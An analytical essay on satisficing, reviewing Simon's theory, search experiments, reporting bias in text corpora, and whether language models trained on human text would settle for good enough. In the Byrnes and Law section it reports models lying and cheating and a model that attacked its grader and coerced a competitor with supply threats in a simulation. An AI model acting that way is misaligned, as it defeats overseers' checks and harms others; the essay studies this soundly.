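# Whether human-written text records satisficing human behavior

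## Satisficing, text prediction and the argument that joins them

Satisficing means setting a standard, considering options as they turn up, and taking the first one that meets it. Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, developed the idea in the 1950s as an alternative to the textbook model of choice, in which a person surveys every option and picks the best. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, get much of their ability from learning to predict text that people wrote. Some people now argue that because people usually settle for good enough, a program that learns from them ought to do the same rather than pursue a goal without limit.

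The inference depends on text being a fair record of how people behave, but people write down only a small part of what they do, invent a good deal of what they write, and revise it. Developers then choose which text to train on.

### Simon's rule

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon set out to replace "economic man", who knows his alternatives, has stable preferences, and can calculate which alternative ranks highest. Simon found no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity. He substituted a much cruder pay-off function with two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. A man selling a house, for example, might count any offer of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. Psychologists call that threshold his aspiration level. If offers come one after another, he takes the first that reaches it. Simon introduced the word "satisfice"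 in a second paper, in 1956.

Let u(x) be how good option x is by the chooser's own standards, and let a be the aspiration level. A satisficer accepts the first x for which u(x) ≥ a, while a maximizer accepts x only if no other option scores higher.

Say a renter scores flats out of 100 and wants at least 70. The flats on her list would score 55, 72 and 90, and she visits them in that order until she takes one. If she is a satisficer, she turns down the first, takes the second and never sees the third. A maximizer would keep looking after the 72, and after the 90 if the list went on, because no score counts as enough. The satisficer would also have taken the 90 if she had seen it first.

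An obvious objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 both meet the house seller's threshold, yet any sane seller would prefer $25,000. Simon's first answer was that the seller may have to accept or reject one offer before hearing the next. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon also described aspiration levels as rising where good options are plentiful and falling where they are scarce, so a renter who has seen ten flats and none above 65 will lower her threshold of 70. When an option has several aspects that the chooser cannot trade off against one another (Simon's example is a job's salary, climate and prestige), each aspect gets its own threshold and the option has to meet them all.

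A choice alone cannot show that someone was satisficing. An appendix to the 1955 paper shows that a house seller gets the highest expected price by accepting an offer on any given day only if it beats what he can expect from waiting. The same rule can be applied to the flats. Suppose there are three, the renter cannot go back to one she has refused, and every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The third flat is worth 50 on average, so she should accept the second if it scores above 50. At the first, waiting is worth 62.5, because half the time the second flat beats 50 and averages 75, and the other half she falls back on the third, worth 50. She therefore rejects the 55 and takes the 72, the same flat the satisficer chose, although she is maximizing her expected score.

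They differ in how much each had to know. Simon thought the cruder rule was more realistic because the calculation requires the whole distribution of scores, which people seldom have. But a sentence like "we took the second place we saw" is consistent with either method. Satisficing is a way of choosing, so a written record that gives only the outcome doesn't show whether someone satisficed.

Simon claimed only that people often seem to use satisficing procedures in complex situations, and he admitted to relying on casual observation. Most of the evidence on how often people satisfice came later.

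### Moderation is more than stopping

People usually hope that language models will be moderate, which involves more than satisficing. A moderate model stops when a result is good enough, keeps its goals limited in scope, and respects norms while pursuing them. A model can easily have one of these traits without the others.

A chess master in a tournament wants to win and works at it as hard as the clock allows. She is optimizing, but her goal is limited to the game and she keeps the rules. Simon, however, used chess to illustrate satisficing. On his account a player needs only a "good" move, whereas classical theory would have her find the "best" one. He tried this on two middle-game positions, in which a sequence of sixteen moves might allow about 10^24 legal variations, and found that he could get by with examining fewer than 100. Both descriptions can be true of the same player, because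 she can settle for a good enough move while still aiming to win. Whether she is satisficing therefore depends on whether we are asking about her choice of moves or about the result of the game.

Simon's inequality does not include the other two traits. It puts no limit on the threshold a, and the utility function u can leave out everything a bystander cares about. A general who adopts the first plan that will take the enemy's capital is satisficing, even though his goal is ambitious. A consultant who does the minimum stops early and wants little, but he is lying if he tells the client that the work is thorough.

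A chooser can also maximize on some criteria and satisfice on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, which still defines satisficing much as Simon did, describes a common example from machine learning, in which an engineer maximizes a classifier's accuracy but only sets acceptable levels for its running time and false positive rate.

### From predicted text to behavior

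A text predictor takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it on an enormous body of text, called the corpus. At each position, the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token slightly more probable. The usual penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

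This penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose that in 100 passages the model cannot tell apart, "we took the" continues with "first" 60 times and "last" 40 times. The model gets the lowest average penalty by assigning 0.6 to "first" and 0.4 to "last". If renters in general take the first decent flat nine times in ten, that affects training only through what they wrote.

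A program generates text from the predictor by drawing a token according to the predicted probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks people underrate how strange this step is. In *Foom & Doom 2* he calls it "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A person who watches somebody skateboard learns something about skateboarding but may not want to try it. A text predictor's output doesn't depend on any such desire, because the probability it assigns to a token is also the probability that the program writes that token.

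At this stage developers have a base model, which continues whatever kind of text it is given, such as a recipe or a quarrel, but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a product. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also collect ratings from people or other models and use reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more common. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, they reward results that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests. This method rewards success whether or not the model reaches it in a way a person would.

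### The argument, premise by premise

With those pieces in place the argument runs as follows.

1. People mostly satisfice.
2. Text records what people do.
3. A predictor reproduces what text records.
4. Later training leaves this in place.

Therefore finished language models mostly satisfice.

Premise 1 is a question for psychologists and economists. A critic can say that people settle for a good enough lunch but not a good enough career, or that what looks like settling is maximizing with the cost of search counted in, as in the renter's calculation. Premise 2 requires the corpus to contain satisficing in roughly the proportion that life does, so it is open to doubts about what people bother to write and what developers keep. Premise 3 is open to challenge from those who distinguish predicting people from imitating them, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky does, and from anyone who suspects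 that models generalize from text in unhuman ways. Critics who point to reinforcement learning are attacking premise 4. If any premise fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but that doesn't show that models maximize, because developers could still train a model to stop at a good enough option.

Premises 2 and 3 also share an ambiguity, because any text involves both the behavior it describes and its author's behavior in writing it. Someone might urge forum readers to compare forty mattresses before buying one, in a post typed in a minute and never reread. The post describes maximizing, but its author clearly settled for good enough in writing it. Conversely, a memoirist might put a chapter about a life of taking things as they came through thirty drafts.

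Text prediction copies enacted behavior fairly directly, because a good predictor has to match features of the token sequence such as how long an answer runs, how polished it is and where the writer breaks off. A model learns described behavior as subject matter. From a thousand accounts of buyers who took the first decent mattress, it learns what such accounts look like. Whether it would choose the same way when shopping depends on a further step of generalization, which premise 3 leaves out. In some documents, the described and enacted behavior are the same. The emails in an email negotiation make up the negotiation itself, and a log of the commands a programmer typed contains most of the work. These documents also most resemble what an AI agent does, since an agent acts by writing.

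### Byrnes and Law

Byrnes defends something close to premises 3 and 4, at least for the models he was describing. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he roughly estimates that when such a model does something skillful, 99 percent of the explanation is that a human would output the same thing in similar circumstances, and post-training accounts for the rest. He supports this with a partly invented example, in which the probability of a correct answer to a hard proof is 10^-50 before any training, 0.1 percent after pretraining (the prediction stage), 1 percent after reinforcement learning on ratings, and 30 percent after training with verifiable rewards. Measured in bits, pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 bits gained, or 95 percent, which is close enough to 99 percent for such rough numbers.

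This is a reasonable argument about where ability comes from, but it gives much weaker support to premise 4. In the same example, post-training multiplies the probability by 300, which would be enough to raise a habit from 0.3 percent of cases to 90 percent. A pretrained model can already either stop or continue, so even a comparatively small effect from post-training could determine which it does.

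Byrnes divides a pretrained model's output into niceness that stays nice, niceness that would turn treacherous given the chance, and a remainder that is grumpy or incoherent. Training on ratings shrinks the remainder but cannot separate the two kinds of niceness, because they look alike. Training on verifiable rewards then favors whatever gets the task done, which he thinks enlarges the treacherous share. He illustrates this with pie charts that he calls oversimplified. As evidence, he cites heavy users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than the previous generation. He also lists weaknesses in the argument that models imitate people: much of the training data is fiction or data dumps, and models sometimes generalize in ways no person would.

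In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Byrnes argues that models which learn by imitation are not ruthless by default, because the humans they imitate are not. His argument concerns respect for norms, not satisficing. He is happy for a ruthless program to play chess or design chips, where the goal is narrow.

Harry Law makes a more hopeful case in the Cosmos Institute essay *Alignment By Default?* (April 2026), arguing that language models might come out partly aligned with human values without special effort. He argues that a model learning to predict human text picks up a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as a reasonable answer. Post-training, in his view, selects within that prior and so does not have to build values from nothing. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 22* summarized the view as a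 predisposition to "understand and pursue human values". That is stronger than Law's wording, since he says he is not suggesting that models work out for themselves which goals are worth pursuing.

Law concedes that the prior depends on the makeup of the corpus, so he leaves premise 2 open. He also responds to the objection that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well is not a saint for that reason. He answers that a model which has learned the full range of human evaluation has the structure that makes post-training work. That seems right, but the range includes people who settle as well as people who never do, and post-training can select for either.

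Law writes that models inherit "all of us" and gives examples from Mythos, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026. On one coding task, Mythos tried to attack the grader after another model had rejected its submission. In a simulated business, it turned a competitor into a dependent customer and threatened to cut off supply to control prices. Law sees this as human behavior under pressure, and he may well be right. But an executive who acted as Mythos did in that simulation would not be settling for an adequate margin. A model's close resemblance to people supports the satisficing argument only if premise 1 is also true, and neither Byrnes nor Law asserts that premise.

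## How often people settle for good enough, and why

Because a final choice, like the renter's, usually fits both satisficing and maximizing, researchers after Simon needed a way to watch people search.

### Watching people stop

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) provides the most direct laboratory evidence. It found that most subjects searched item by item and stopped when they reached a satisfactory level. Students at New York University chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Each amount was written out in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions, so working out its value took some effort. The amounts averaged about $4 and went up to $35, with large ones rare. Even with no time limit, students missed the best option in almost 38 percent of rounds. On the hardest lists, they missed it 65 percent of the time and gave up $7.12 on average.

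These failures could have come from bad arithmetic. In a second experiment, 76 students could change their selection as often as they liked for two minutes. The computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, revealed only afterwards. This gave them a reason to always keep the best option they had found so far selected, so their clicks recorded how the search went.

Caplin and colleagues estimated one stopping threshold for each type of list. Stopping at that threshold matched about 86 percent of observations for simple sums and 78 percent for complicated ones, compared with 50 percent for stopping at random. Students who found a large amount early finished quickly, so they weren't simply stopping after a fixed time. Bad arithmetic couldn't explain the results either, because students who checked everything but added badly would have switched to worse options much more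 often than these students did.

The rule's fit is somewhat overstated because the researchers estimated the thresholds from the 68 students whose clicks looked clearly different from random switching, then checked the rule against the same experiment. Some students' behavior fit the rule badly. Still, the students seem unlikely to have been comparing all forty options.

Evidence from other settings is more mixed. *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose and found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing. *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing* (De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2012) found that whether online shoppers kept searching did not depend on the prices they had already seen, although it would if they stopped at a good enough price.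 The data fitted better with shoppers deciding in advance how many searches to make, which limits their search but involves no aspiration level for price.

Chess players are an interesting case because they are trying to win. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2024) examined about 227 million endgame moves by nearly 250,000 experienced players on lichess.org. Computers have solved endgames with up to six pieces, so the researchers knew whether each move was winning, drawing or losing.

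Salant and Spenkuch's test uses the fact that some winning chess moves are harder to assess than others, for example because checkmate is further off. If one of several winning moves becomes harder to assess, a satisficer who examines moves in turn is more likely to pass over it, so she chooses the others more often. A maximizer compares her estimates of all the moves she considers, and a noisier estimate is more likely to come out on top by accident, so she chooses the others less often. The players behaved like satisficers, even in games with long time limits. Among players with at least a thousand recorded choices, the test could statistically reject maximization for more than 80 percent.

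These games were rated, and players seem to care intensely about their ratings, so settling for a good enough move does not suggest they would be content with a draw.

### A questionnaire for maximizers

Psychologists have asked whether some people are satisficers by temperament. *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) introduced a questionnaire of 13 statements, such as "I never settle for second best", which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The 1,747 people who took it included students, nurses, travelers at a train station and people waiting for jury duty. Their average score was 3.88, and individual scores ran from 1.15 to 6.62. High scorers, who lean toward maximizing, reported more regret and depression and less happiness.

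No score on the scale marks where satisficing begins, and different statements would give a different average. An average just below the midpoint therefore doesn't show that the population leans slightly toward settling for good enough.

Researchers have also long disputed what the questionnaire measures. Some statements concern high standards, some concern searching through alternatives (such as flicking through television channels), and others concern finding decisions hard, including one about writing several drafts of even simple things. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, objected that many of the items stray from the definition of maximizing. On their own scale, which focuses on high standards, maximizers were no less satisfied with life.

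*On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (Cheek and Schwartz, 2016) lists 11 published measures of maximizing. Some leave out difficulty in deciding, one leaves out high standards, and some treat satisficing as a separate trait rather than a low score. Schwartz led the 2002 work, but he and Cheek now prefer to define maximizing as the goal of choosing the best, pursued by searching through alternatives. They treat regret and difficulty as causes or results. This seems to me the right reading of Simon, but it means that much of the older evidence about unhappy maximizers mixes maximizing with its possible causes and results. The questionnaires show that people differ, but they can't show what fraction of people, or of choices, are satisficing.

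### Car dealers, taxi drivers and firms

*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviewed more than sixty years of research and found thresholds in many kinds of work outside the laboratory. Almost all used-car dealers in one study set a high price, held it for a fixed period, and then cut it, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. Two nearly identical cars on the same lot can therefore have different prices because one has been there longer. Most taxi drivers in another study ended their shifts after a fixed number of hours or a fixed amount of income. Developers of office towers and malls said they invested if they could expect at least a certain percentage return within two or three years.

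Firms also set themselves targets, based mostly on their own past performance. In one influential account, a firm keeps its routines while results stay above the target and looks for new ones only when results fall below it.

The car dealers still care about profit. They hold prices for a shorter time where there are more competitors and potential buyers, because a car that goes unsold there is a quicker sign that the price is too high. Across the market, a standard economic model of competing sellers fits the average price and the spread of prices well, but it fails to predict how individual dealers change their prices over time, which the simple rule does predict. So a dealer can follow a satisficing procedure to try to make as much money as possible.

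The review discusses hiring through a mathematical puzzle, the secretary problem, and has no data from employers. In the puzzle, an employer sees candidates in random order, cannot call anyone back, and wants the very best one. Her best plan is to pass over roughly the first 37 percent and then hire the first candidate who beats all of them. People in experiments stop sooner. This isn't clear evidence of settling, because stopping sooner is also the right plan for an employer who wants a good hire on average and doesn't insist on the single best.

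### Maximizing with the costs counted

The secretary problem leads back to the objection that satisficing is only maximizing with search costs counted. Caplin and colleagues give a formula for this. Let c be the expected cost of checking one more option, and let F be the distribution of values. Someone who can always go back to an earlier option should stop when she holds more than r, where

$$\int_r^\infty (z-r)\,dF(z)=c.$$

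The left side is the average improvement from one more option when she already holds r. She stops when that improvement is less than the cost.

In their experiment, the amounts followed an exponential distribution with an average of about $4. Ignoring the $35 cap, the formula becomes 4e^(−r/4) = c, so the threshold is r = 4 ln(4/c). The table compares a maximizer who uses this threshold with a satisficer who always wants at least $10, when both have just found an option worth $12.

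| Cost of checking one option | Maximizer's threshold | Options she checks on average | Maximizer offered $12 | Satisficer offered $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $5.55 | 4 | takes it | takes it |
| 32 cents | $10.10 | 12.5 | takes it | takes it |
| 10 cents | $14.76 | 40 | keeps looking | takes it |
| 1 cent | $23.97 | 400 | keeps looking | takes it |

When search costs 32 cents an option, the maximizer and the satisficer are almost impossible to tell apart. If the cost changes, the satisficer keeps her old standard, while the maximizer becomes more demanding when search is cheaper and less demanding when it is more expensive. At $1 an option, the maximizer would accept $8, which the satisficer would turn down.

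The students' behavior lies somewhere between the two. Their thresholds fell when the sums were harder, as the cost explanation predicts. But their thresholds also depended on the length of the list, which is not part of the formula. With simple sums and no time limit, the estimated threshold was $10.05 for 10 options and $16.38 for 40. For costs alone to explain this, checking an option would have to cost 32 cents on the short list and about 7 cents on the long one, although the sums were no easier. The researchers also expected a maximizer's threshold to fall during the rounds that paid at a random moment, since later effort was less likely to count, but they found no evidence that the students' thresholds fell. They suggest that students may have used a rule of thumb that works tolerably in many situations, as Simon proposed.

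Someone who thinks people settle for good enough to save effort can answer that using a rule of thumb also saves effort. Artinger and colleagues report that people who can learn from experience come close to an optimal stopping rule. They also say a difficulty with this defense is that working out the best amount of effort takes effort, as does working out how much effort to spend on that. At some point, a person has to stop calculating without having worked out that it is best to stop.

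Simple rules sometimes outperform complicated ones even when thinking takes no time or effort. With little data, a complicated method can mistake accidents in the data for patterns. One common method for choosing investments would need about 250 years of stock data to beat an equal split among 25 assets. This advantage of simple methods weakens as data accumulates, and people who use them for this reason may still want the best result.

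### What would remain without the costs

Suppose a software agent can check an option for one cent, while a person doing the same spends effort worth 32 cents. If people stop at $10 because looking is tiresome, an agent with the same aims should keep looking until it finds about $24, since each check takes it less effort. If people stop because they want $10 and no more, an agent that shares that preference will stop where they do. A record of people taking $12 is consistent with both explanations. A program trained on that record might learn to stop where people do, or it might learn to weigh effort against gain, and it would behave differently in the two cases only once checking took much less effort.

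People clearly settle for good enough in some cases because their time and attention are limited. The students set lower thresholds when the sums were harder, and Artinger and colleagues cite experiments in which people under time pressure switched to simpler strategies.

Diminishing returns may also lead people to settle for good enough. A second dinner is worth less than the first, and Simon's two-valued scale can roughly represent a value that levels off. An agent would keep this kind of moderation only if its own values leveled off in the same way. Searching also has diminishing returns, because the better the option a person already has, the less likely the next one is to beat it. But that alone is never a reason to stop. The maximizer in the table stops only because each further look reduces its payoff.

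Social sanction is harder to assess. People may hold back because others would resent or punish them, and such restraint could disappear in an agent that nobody is watching. Cheek and Schwartz cite a study in which maximizers, unlike satisficers, chose differently in public and in private. This suggests an audience affects some people's choices, but it is not evidence that fear of disapproval makes them settle for less.

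Some evidence suggests that people have a lasting tendency either to maximize or to settle for good enough, though this tendency seems fairly easy to disturb. When 102 students took the 2002 questionnaire four times over nine months, their first scores correlated with their later ones at 0.73 to 0.82. But Cheek and Schwartz also describe experiments in which people put into a maximizing frame of mind felt more regret and were more likely to return or exchange what they had chosen.

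Even a true satisficer may keep searching when nothing meets her standard. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, cite studies in which animals that expect too little food tend to prefer variable sources, while animals that expect enough tend to prefer reliable ones. In their mathematical model, an agent multiplies each action's surplus or shortfall against a target by the share of past trials spent on that action. When every action falls short, the least tried ones look least bad, so the agent keeps exploring, and it never settles if the target is out of reach.

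### Where people push hard

A crisis may also change how people and firms judge what is enough. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of news magazines in which firms close to bankruptcy stopped judging themselves mainly by their own past and began to watch their competitors' performance. Competition can change the standard too. A chess player who wants a rating of 2000 can relax once she reaches it, but if she wants to be the best in her club, her target moves whenever a rival improves. Schwartz and colleagues likewise note that people often judge "the best" salary or restaurant meal by what others have.

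Maximizers may be concentrated in certain careers. Cheek and Schwartz report that among college seniors looking for jobs, maximizers found positions paying about $7,500 a year more than satisficers did, though the maximizers were often less satisfied with their decisions. If elite professions select for such results, their members will be less moderate than the population they came from. But markets don't always select for maximizing. In one simulation that Artinger and colleagues discuss, firms that maximized expected profit did not consistently outlast firms that satisficed, and survival depended heavily on starting conditions.

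There is no comparable experiment on rulers, and history is a poor sample because historical records cover conquerors better than kings who stayed at home. Some rulers kept wanting more however much they won. Alexander the Great had already taken the Persian Empire when he reached the Hyphasis river in India in 326 BC. Ancient historians describe him as wanting to go further, but he turned back because his soldiers refused to follow him.

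## Which choices get written down, and in what form

Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. For example, histories omit most kings who stayed at home, and most lunches never appear in diaries. This bias affects text before any editor or developer works on it. Someone who took the first decent option seldom has much to tell, so reporting bias could remove the conduct that is supposed to make language models moderate.

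### Why people leave out the ordinary

Gordon and Van Durme wrote *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) for people who build programs that gather general knowledge from text. Such programs were commonly built on the assumption that the more often a claim appears, the more likely it is to be true. To show the problem with this assumption, Gordon and Van Durme looked up how often various words and phrases occur in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

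| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| spoke | 11,577,917 |
| laughed | 3,904,519 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

A program that estimated how often things happen from these counts would rate murder as more common than breathing, and being late as fifteen times as common as being on time. "Won the race" also occurs six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

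Gordon and Van Durme give two causes. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, a rule of conversation that people should say as much as the listener needs and no more. People don't write "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because the reader can supply the second half. The other is that people want to be interesting. A report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed and people killed, but doesn't mention the chipmunks. An unusual fact isn't always interesting enough to report. A scratch on someone's left bicep is rarer than brown hair, but hardly anyone would mention it.

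Both causes seem to make satisficing less likely to be written down. A reader learns almost nothing from "I looked at two kettles and bought the second", while a man who tested thirty kettles has material for a long article. A good enough choice becomes worth telling mainly when it goes wrong, and "we hired the first builder who called back" sounds like the start of a complaint. If that pattern is common, text would contain too few examples of satisficing and would also make it look like a mistake. This is a guess from the general mechanism, because Gordon and Van Durme counted acts such as hugging and did not study how people choose.

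Ordinary conduct does get into text indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they normally sleep every day. A joke about a man who made a spreadsheet to choose a toaster only works if most people don't make one. Gordon and Van Durme recommend that programs look for sentences like these, though they warn that even in such indirect mentions, "plane that crashed" is more common than "plane that landed".

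### How selection changes the mix

A short formula shows how far reporting bias can shift the picture. Let p_i be the share of real choices that are of kind i, and let w_i be that kind's selection weight, which for now means the chance that somebody writes such a choice down. The share of written choices that are of kind i is then

$$s_i=\frac{p_i\,w_i}{\sum_j p_j\,w_j}.$$

Suppose people settle for a good enough option in 95 of every 100 choices and look for the best one in the other 5. Suppose also that they write about 1 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second. On average, that produces 0.95 written accounts of settling and 1 of looking for the best. About 51 percent of the accounts (1/1.95) would then describe a search for the best option, even though only 5 percent of the choices involved one.

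These numbers are invented. Only the ratio between the two selection weights matters, so weights of 0.1 percent and 2 percent would give the same result. If people were only three times as likely to write up a search for the best as a decision to settle, searches for the best would make up about 14 percent of the text. If people preferred to write about settling, that share would fall below 5 percent. The conclusion depends heavily on this ratio, which nobody seems to have measured for satisficing.

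Rough ratios are available for other subjects. Gordon and Van Durme compared the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 with the number of times their web text mentions each type. Car crashes numbered about 4.3 million and had 1.7 million mentions, or 0.4 per crash. Plane crashes, counting any event that damaged the plane, numbered 83 and had about 604,000 mentions, or about 7,300 per crash. That is about 18,000 times as many mentions per crash as for cars. Planes made up 0.002 percent of the combined car and plane crashes and 26 percent of the mentions. The comparison is loose, since people on the web also write about crashes in other years and countries, and in films.

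News coverage shows gaps of a similar size. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage of those causes by the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 percent of the deaths and 7 percent of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was more than 18,000. The three outlets' coverage differed little, despite their quite different politics.

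The crash and news figures make a large distortion believable, and a ratio of 20 for best-seeking looks modest beside them. They are weak evidence of the distortion's size for everyday choices such as buying a kettle, because violent death fascinates people more and newspapers select for novelty more harshly than most kinds of writing. The figures are more relevant to another part of moderation, respect for norms. Reporters have little to write about people who keep the rules, so accounts of rule-breaking pile up, though many of those accounts also record that someone disapproved or went to prison.

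Even in the invented example, 49 percent of the written choices are satisficing ones. A model trained on that text would have plenty of satisficing to learn from, but it would learn the wrong proportion of satisficing to other choices.

### Whether models inherit the bias

Most tests of this have used color, because researchers can ask people what color things are and compare the answers with text. For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colors. In the Google Books collection, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Among objects with one typical color, such as carrots, the color mentioned most often in books was the right one only 43.9 percent of the time. The best language model they tested was right 42.9 percent of the time, no better than counting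 words.

*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to shape, material and size, and found that larger models did not do better, though all the models it tested were small. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the color test with much bigger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Given five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model got 82.3 percent of the single-color objects right and the largest PaLM model got 80.8 percent. As PaLM grew, its color rankings moved closer to people's judgments and slightly further from the counts in books. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's remaining errors and found only one clear mistake, which was calling picnic baskets red.

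So scale can overcome some reporting bias. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may pick up typical colors from longer passages, or may have learned that a word like "most" signals the typical case. Their test question began "It is known that most", so it called for the typical color. A model can answer that correctly and still write about green bananas more often than yellow ones, since its training rewards matching the frequencies in books. By analogy, a model might correctly answer that most people buy the first decent kettle, yet write stories full of people hunting for the best one.

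*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that the color results carry over to human conduct. It studied models trained on images and their captions. People who write captions tend to leave out how many things there are, where they are relative to each other, what happened before or after, and what is absent. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1 percent of the captions in one web collection of billions of images give usable information about spatial relations. On tests of whether models could handle these four kinds of information, openly available models scored 54 points below people on average, and adding data or model size did not produce the missing skills by default. Training on descriptions that people wrote specifically to include the missing information did help.

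Kamath and colleagues explain that color is easier for a model because black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same color, so a model that has seen one can recognize the other, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Satisficing is surely closer to "before" than to "black", because accepting a flat looks little like accepting a chess move.

Questions about color also have an agreed answer, and the tests mostly require only the most common one. To learn how people choose, a model would need data on how often they make each choice, which varies with the person and the stakes.

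Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, studied something closer to human conduct. They had three models fill in verbs after phrases such as "The person is", and compared the models' scores for those verbs with estimates of how often people do each thing in a lifetime. Overall, the scores were further from these estimates than raw text counts were. The models did better than the counts on some routine acts, such as blinking and eating, but worse on breathing and thinking, and they exaggerated dying even more than the text did. Shwartz and Choi also had models continue short stories. After a man turned on a faucet, one model had the water run in a steady stream, and another had his blood spray everywhere. The largest of these models was very small by current standards, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a modern one would do better.

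A different test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested whether five models gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability. They did so about 96 percent of the time when the other sentence described an impossible event, as in "the teacher bought the laptop" and "the laptop bought the teacher". When the other event was merely unlikely, as in "the nanny tutored the boy" and "the boy tutored the nanny", the models were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for people. The gap was smaller for larger models, but it remained.

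Kauf and colleagues offer reporting bias as one explanation. People write about unlikely events often enough to make them look ordinary, but almost never write about impossible ones. If that is right, it matters for satisficing because settling for a good enough option and searching for a better one are both possible, and a model would have to judge which is more common.

Word association is a competing explanation. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) reports the same gap in 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and finds that models rely heavily on whether a word fits the topic. In the hardest comparison, no model did better than chance. The models often gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". Reporting bias can't explain that, because people don't write about brakes giving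 out tickets. Some of the models' difficulty with unlikely events may therefore come from word association, and correcting the proportions in the corpus would not fix that part.

### Routine in amateur fiction

Fiction contains a surprising amount of ordinary life. For *Augur*, Fast, McGrath and colleagues (2016) built a database of human activities from 600,000 stories on Wattpad, a website where amateur writers share their work. They meant it to help devices guess what their owners are doing. The database links 54,075 activities to the objects that appear near them. Characters take a shower before putting on a shirt and tie, and they pay after ordering coffee. Fast and colleagues say that such mundane patterns are far more common than dramatic ones.

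A check for bias covered 100 objects and the ten activities that the database linked most closely to each. Five online workers per object imagined a random person near it 100 times and estimated how often that person would do each activity. For 84 percent of the activities, the database was within 4 percent of the workers' average. Some large misses among the rest brought the average error to about 12 percent, roughly twice that of an individual worker. Most of the large misses came from vague verbs. For example, characters "look" at clocks much more often than they "check the time". A smaller group of errors came from drama in the stories, where cats did almost nothing but hiss.

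This fits with the web counts, where "spoke" and "laughed" are also more common than "murdered". Writers can greatly exaggerate how common violence is and still write mostly about people talking.

The test is limited because it relied on workers' estimates, not observations of people near pianos. It also fixed the object in advance, so it shows that writers know what people do at a piano, but it doesn't show how often people are near one. Fast and colleagues suggest that fiction departs from life more in its plots and situations than in its small actions. For example, a character is more likely than a reader to stand trial for murder, but she behaves in the courtroom much as anyone would.

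If stories record routine acts, they probably also record some satisficing as background detail. A character may walk into the nearest café and order a coffee, with no sign that she compared cafés first. But the author may have left out a search for the same reason she leaves out breathing. *Augur* is good evidence that writers record routine acts. It's weaker evidence about how people choose, because its database records that someone bought groceries but not what she passed over.

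### What revision removes

Revision hides even more of the process. A reader of a published essay doesn't see the drafts, the abandoned ideas, or the author deciding that the essay is good enough. A research paper usually presents the method that worked, and an account of a big decision tends to give the reasons in a different order from the one in which the person considered them.

High quality in a published text doesn't show that its author was looking for the best draft rather than stopping at one that was good enough. Suppose a writer scores her drafts out of 100, every score is equally likely, and she publishes the first draft that reaches 80. She will need five drafts on average, and her published work will average 90. Another writer always produces five drafts and publishes the best, and his work will average about 83. The first writer is the satisficer, yet her published work scores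 higher on average. Real drafts build on one another, so the exact figures mean little.

A model trained on both writers' published work would learn to produce pages that score in the eighties and nineties. Its training data would include none of the rejected drafts, which average four per page, so it would not learn how much effort people put into reaching that standard or when they give up.

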